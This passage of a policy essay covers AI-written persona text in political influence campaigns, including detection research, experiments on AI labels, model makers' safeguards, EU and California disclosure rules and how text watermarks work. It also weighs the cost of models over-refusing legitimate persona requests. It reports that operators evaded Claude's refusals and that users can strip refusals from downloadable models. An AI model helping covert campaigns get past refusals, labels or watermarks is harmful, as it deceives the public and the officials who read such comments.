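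The experiment is the stronger evidence, because Grimme knew which messages were artificial. That information was not available for the election posts. A rise in flagged posts could partly reflect ordinary people using chatbots to edit their writing, and thousands of people discussing the same debate at the same time can look coordinated.

Investigators can also look for coordination without judging who or what wrote the text. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) found very similar patterns in campaigns on several continents. Its explanation is that people paid to pose as supporters do not care about the cause, so they put little effort into making their accounts distinctive. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Detecting influence campaigns on X with AI and network science* describes a related method. It combines several kinds of similarity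 in what accounts share into one network, then uses machine learning to identify accounts that probably belong to a campaign.

Language models weaken the first explanation, because a model can write in a different voice for each of a thousand accounts. The accounts still have to promote the same message at about the same time. But real activists also do this when their organisation asks them to write to an official by a certain date, so coordination alone does not prove deception. A platform may be able to find out that one person controls all the accounts, but researchers outside the company usually cannot.

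### Does an AI label weaken the message?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly attributed the message to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Almost 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so a label of this kind probably removes less than a fifth of the effect.

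*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested labels in conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label based on the European Union's design. Nearly everyone shown the label remembered it. It probably failed to reduce the effect because it gave them no new information, since at least 98 per cent of every group, including the one that saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

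A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue and the order to hide its aim. The effect fell to 6.3 points. People in this group argued back more and supported heavier penalties for the campaign. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from that of learning that it was supposed to hide it, which most people would find more offensive. A disclosure like this also works only if the campaign tells the truth about its instructions.

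Other research seems to contradict these results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier studies, reports that people often respond more sceptically to text labelled as AI-written. In one study, participants liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of a health authority. In another, they rated arguments with an AI label as less persuasive. But ratings of persuasiveness are a poor guide to whether people change their minds, which Gallegos and colleagues measured directly.

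Labels can also fail because readers overlook them. In a German experiment with a short text about nutrition, only about 42 per cent of people who saw the AI label recalled that the text had mentioned a source (Hedrih 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). Many posts also have no label. According to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, 86 per cent of the AI-generated posts that one project tracked in the 2025 German election campaign lacked proper labelling. If readers come to expect labels on AI text, they may trust unlabelled AI text more.

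These experiments tested impersonal arguments, so they are only an indirect guide to persona text. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals, which would include the propane paragraph. The label's wording would matter too, because "AI-generated" could mean that a real woman had a chatbot tidy up her letter, while "this person does not exist" rules out that reading. An experiment could compare the two labels on the same story.

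### What model makers can stop

The company that runs a model can see the requests made to it, which readers and platforms cannot. A single request for a rural voter's opinion looks the same whether it comes from a novelist, a pollster or a covert campaign. A request for 50 such opinions that must look spontaneous, followed by another 50 the next day, is much stronger evidence of a covert campaign. Anthropic's usage policy accordingly forbids deceptive uses of personas rather than personas themselves.

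A company can respond to a violation by having its model refuse the request, banning the account, and warning others. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September 2026 report, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Such information can include what investigators call indicators, which are the names, websites and account details that identify an operation.

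The number of banned accounts does not show how well these safeguards work, because the operators may have opened new accounts or switched to another model. The case reports are not very encouraging, since the Malaysian operator got around Claude's refusals and Iran's invented journalists kept publishing after one of their names became public. Sharing indicators helps only if the people who receive a persona's work, editors in the Iranian case, check it against them.

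Restricting only the most capable models would not have stopped these campaigns either, because persona text does not need the best model available. The misuse that Anthropic describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case unrelated to influence operations, none of it involved the more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

Safeguards are harder to enforce on models that anyone can download. The developers of these models cannot monitor the people who run them or withdraw copies already downloaded, and users can remove a model's refusals. A company's safeguards therefore protect the public mainly from people who need that company's model or do not bother to use another.

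This affects how strict the safeguards should be. Suppose one in 200 requests for political persona text comes from a covert campaign. A model that refused them all would turn away 199 other requests for each one from a campaign, and the campaign could move to a downloadable model within a day. A researcher studying how that particular model portrays Republicans or Muslims could not switch to another. The post-trained models in Lyman and colleagues' study already hinder such research, though less severely, because they toned down prejudice.

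Refusing a request is easier to justify when its purpose is clear from the text, such as a request for a letter to an agency in the name of a real person who has not agreed to it. For other requests, monitoring an account's behavior over time hinders researchers less than refusing the topic, but it gives the company more access to what its customers write. Developers could also give vetted researchers less restricted versions of their models without changing the rules for everyone else.

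### Standards for surveys

Synthetic respondents raise a different problem, because researchers can use them honestly and still mislead readers who do not know how the figures were produced. Professional bodies have long dealt with unclear methods by requiring disclosure. Under its code of ethics, as revised in 2021, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asks members who publish survey results to report details such as who paid for the survey, how they recruited the sample, the exact questions, the dates and the weighting.

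Some of these items have no clear equivalent in a silicon sample, because it has no recruited respondents. Errors found in earlier tests suggest that a publisher should instead name the exact version of the model and the date, since updates can change the answers, and publish the full prompts, including the order of the facts in them. The publisher should also report which human data went into the personas and how far off the method was on similar questions with known answers. It should not present the number of personas as a sample size with a margin of error, because that margin leaves out the model's bias.

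Disclosure lets other researchers find mistakes, but it does not make the estimate more accurate. It applies only to organisations that accept the standard, and it does little for people who see just a headline unless the headline includes the word "simulated".

Fabricated answers to human surveys require other safeguards. Identity checks backfired when Pew tested them with voter records. Random selection keeps invented people out, but it costs more. Researchers who can't afford a random sample for a whole study could buy a few questions on a survey that uses one and compare the results with their opt-in survey, especially for rare opinions.

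### Disclosure laws and their dates

California's bot-disclosure act took effect in 2019. According to GovTech, it requires automated accounts used to influence people about political or commercial matters to disclose that they are bots, but it does not mention AI. Because the act focuses on automation, it does little about a person who posts model-written comments by hand under an invented name. Its political part concerns votes in elections, so it also does not cover emails to a regulator about gas heaters. SB 1159, California's new law on false contacts with government agencies, fills part of that gap.

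In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act sets the main transparency duties. They began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, notes that they cover both the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. The parts most relevant to persona text are:

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Applies from |
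|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), newer systems | Providers | Mark output as AI-generated in a form that machines can read | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), systems already on the market | Providers | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 50(4) | Those who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

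An amending regulation set the later date by giving older systems four extra months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Breaking the marking rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Unlike a duty to label posts, Article 50(2) binds the company that runs the model, so text can carry a mark even when the user wants to hide its origin. One way to mark text is a statistical watermark. At each step, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the software slightly favours one. Someone with the key can count the tokens from the favoured halves, which make up about 50 per cent of human text and perhaps 65 per cent of marked text. A marked post of 40 tokens would have about 26 favoured tokens, but about 4 per cent of human posts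 of that length would have at least 26 by chance. A human text of 400 tokens would almost never reach the corresponding count of 260. Watermarks are therefore another safeguard that works better on long articles, or on many posts together, than on one comment.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Ball objects that a mark only machines can read does not inform ordinary people. A neighbour who sees the propane paragraph on the forum cannot check it unless the forum runs a detector or the model's provider offers one to the public. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer also controls the software that would have to add the mark. The last deadline passed only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge how many companies comply.

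The EU requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and name the sponsor, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* proposes a similar rule for persuasive AI. The proposal fits the paper's experimental results, in which people responded to learning the campaign's aims but not to learning that the speaker was an AI. A covert operation would ignore such a rule, but a domestic lobbying campaign with a public client and an office has more to lose by breaking it.

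The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Gallegos and colleagues mention two labelling bills from 2023, neither of which became law. Marcum and Paine point to a request for information about how agencies process public comments on proposed rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures, published it on 26 October 2026. In 2021 the conference had recommended that agencies let people ask them to remove or anonymise comments falsely submitted in their names. A request for information creates no duties, and any technical fix would have to reach many separate systems, since 129 agencies do not take part in regulations.gov, by Marcum and Paine's count.

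### Anonymity and free speech

Rules against fake speakers can also harm real people who have reasons to hide their names. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature violated the right to free speech. A tenant who complains about a landlord, or a gas company employee who supports the appliance rule, may need the same protection.

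An AI label reveals less about who wrote a post than a name does, but enforcing a labeling requirement can still expose people, because a platform or court may have to identify the person behind a suspicious post to determine whether a model wrote it. With the detector in the earlier example, 490 of the 680 people under suspicion would have written their own posts, and some of them would stop posting rather than prove that they had.

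Gayo Avello objects more generally, asking why synthetic texts should threaten democracy when human ones do not. It is hard to see why an ordinary political argument should need a special rule because a model wrote it. Persona text is different when it misleads readers about how many people hold a view or what has happened to them. McIntyre's leaflets did not identify her, but she was a real parent who opposed the tax.

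This is a reason for laws to target false claims about people rather than AI text in general. SB 1159 does this, but a prosecutor must prove that the sender acted knowingly, which may be difficult when a client, a consultant and a software company each handled part of the campaign.

Agencies can avoid some of the conflict by asking for proof only when they need it. An unsigned comment pointing out an error in a cost estimate is useful whoever wrote it, because the agency can check the arithmetic. If officials want to cite the woman outside town as evidence that rural homes depend on propane during power cuts, they can ask her for an electricity bill, or ask the utility how often the power failed on her road last winter.
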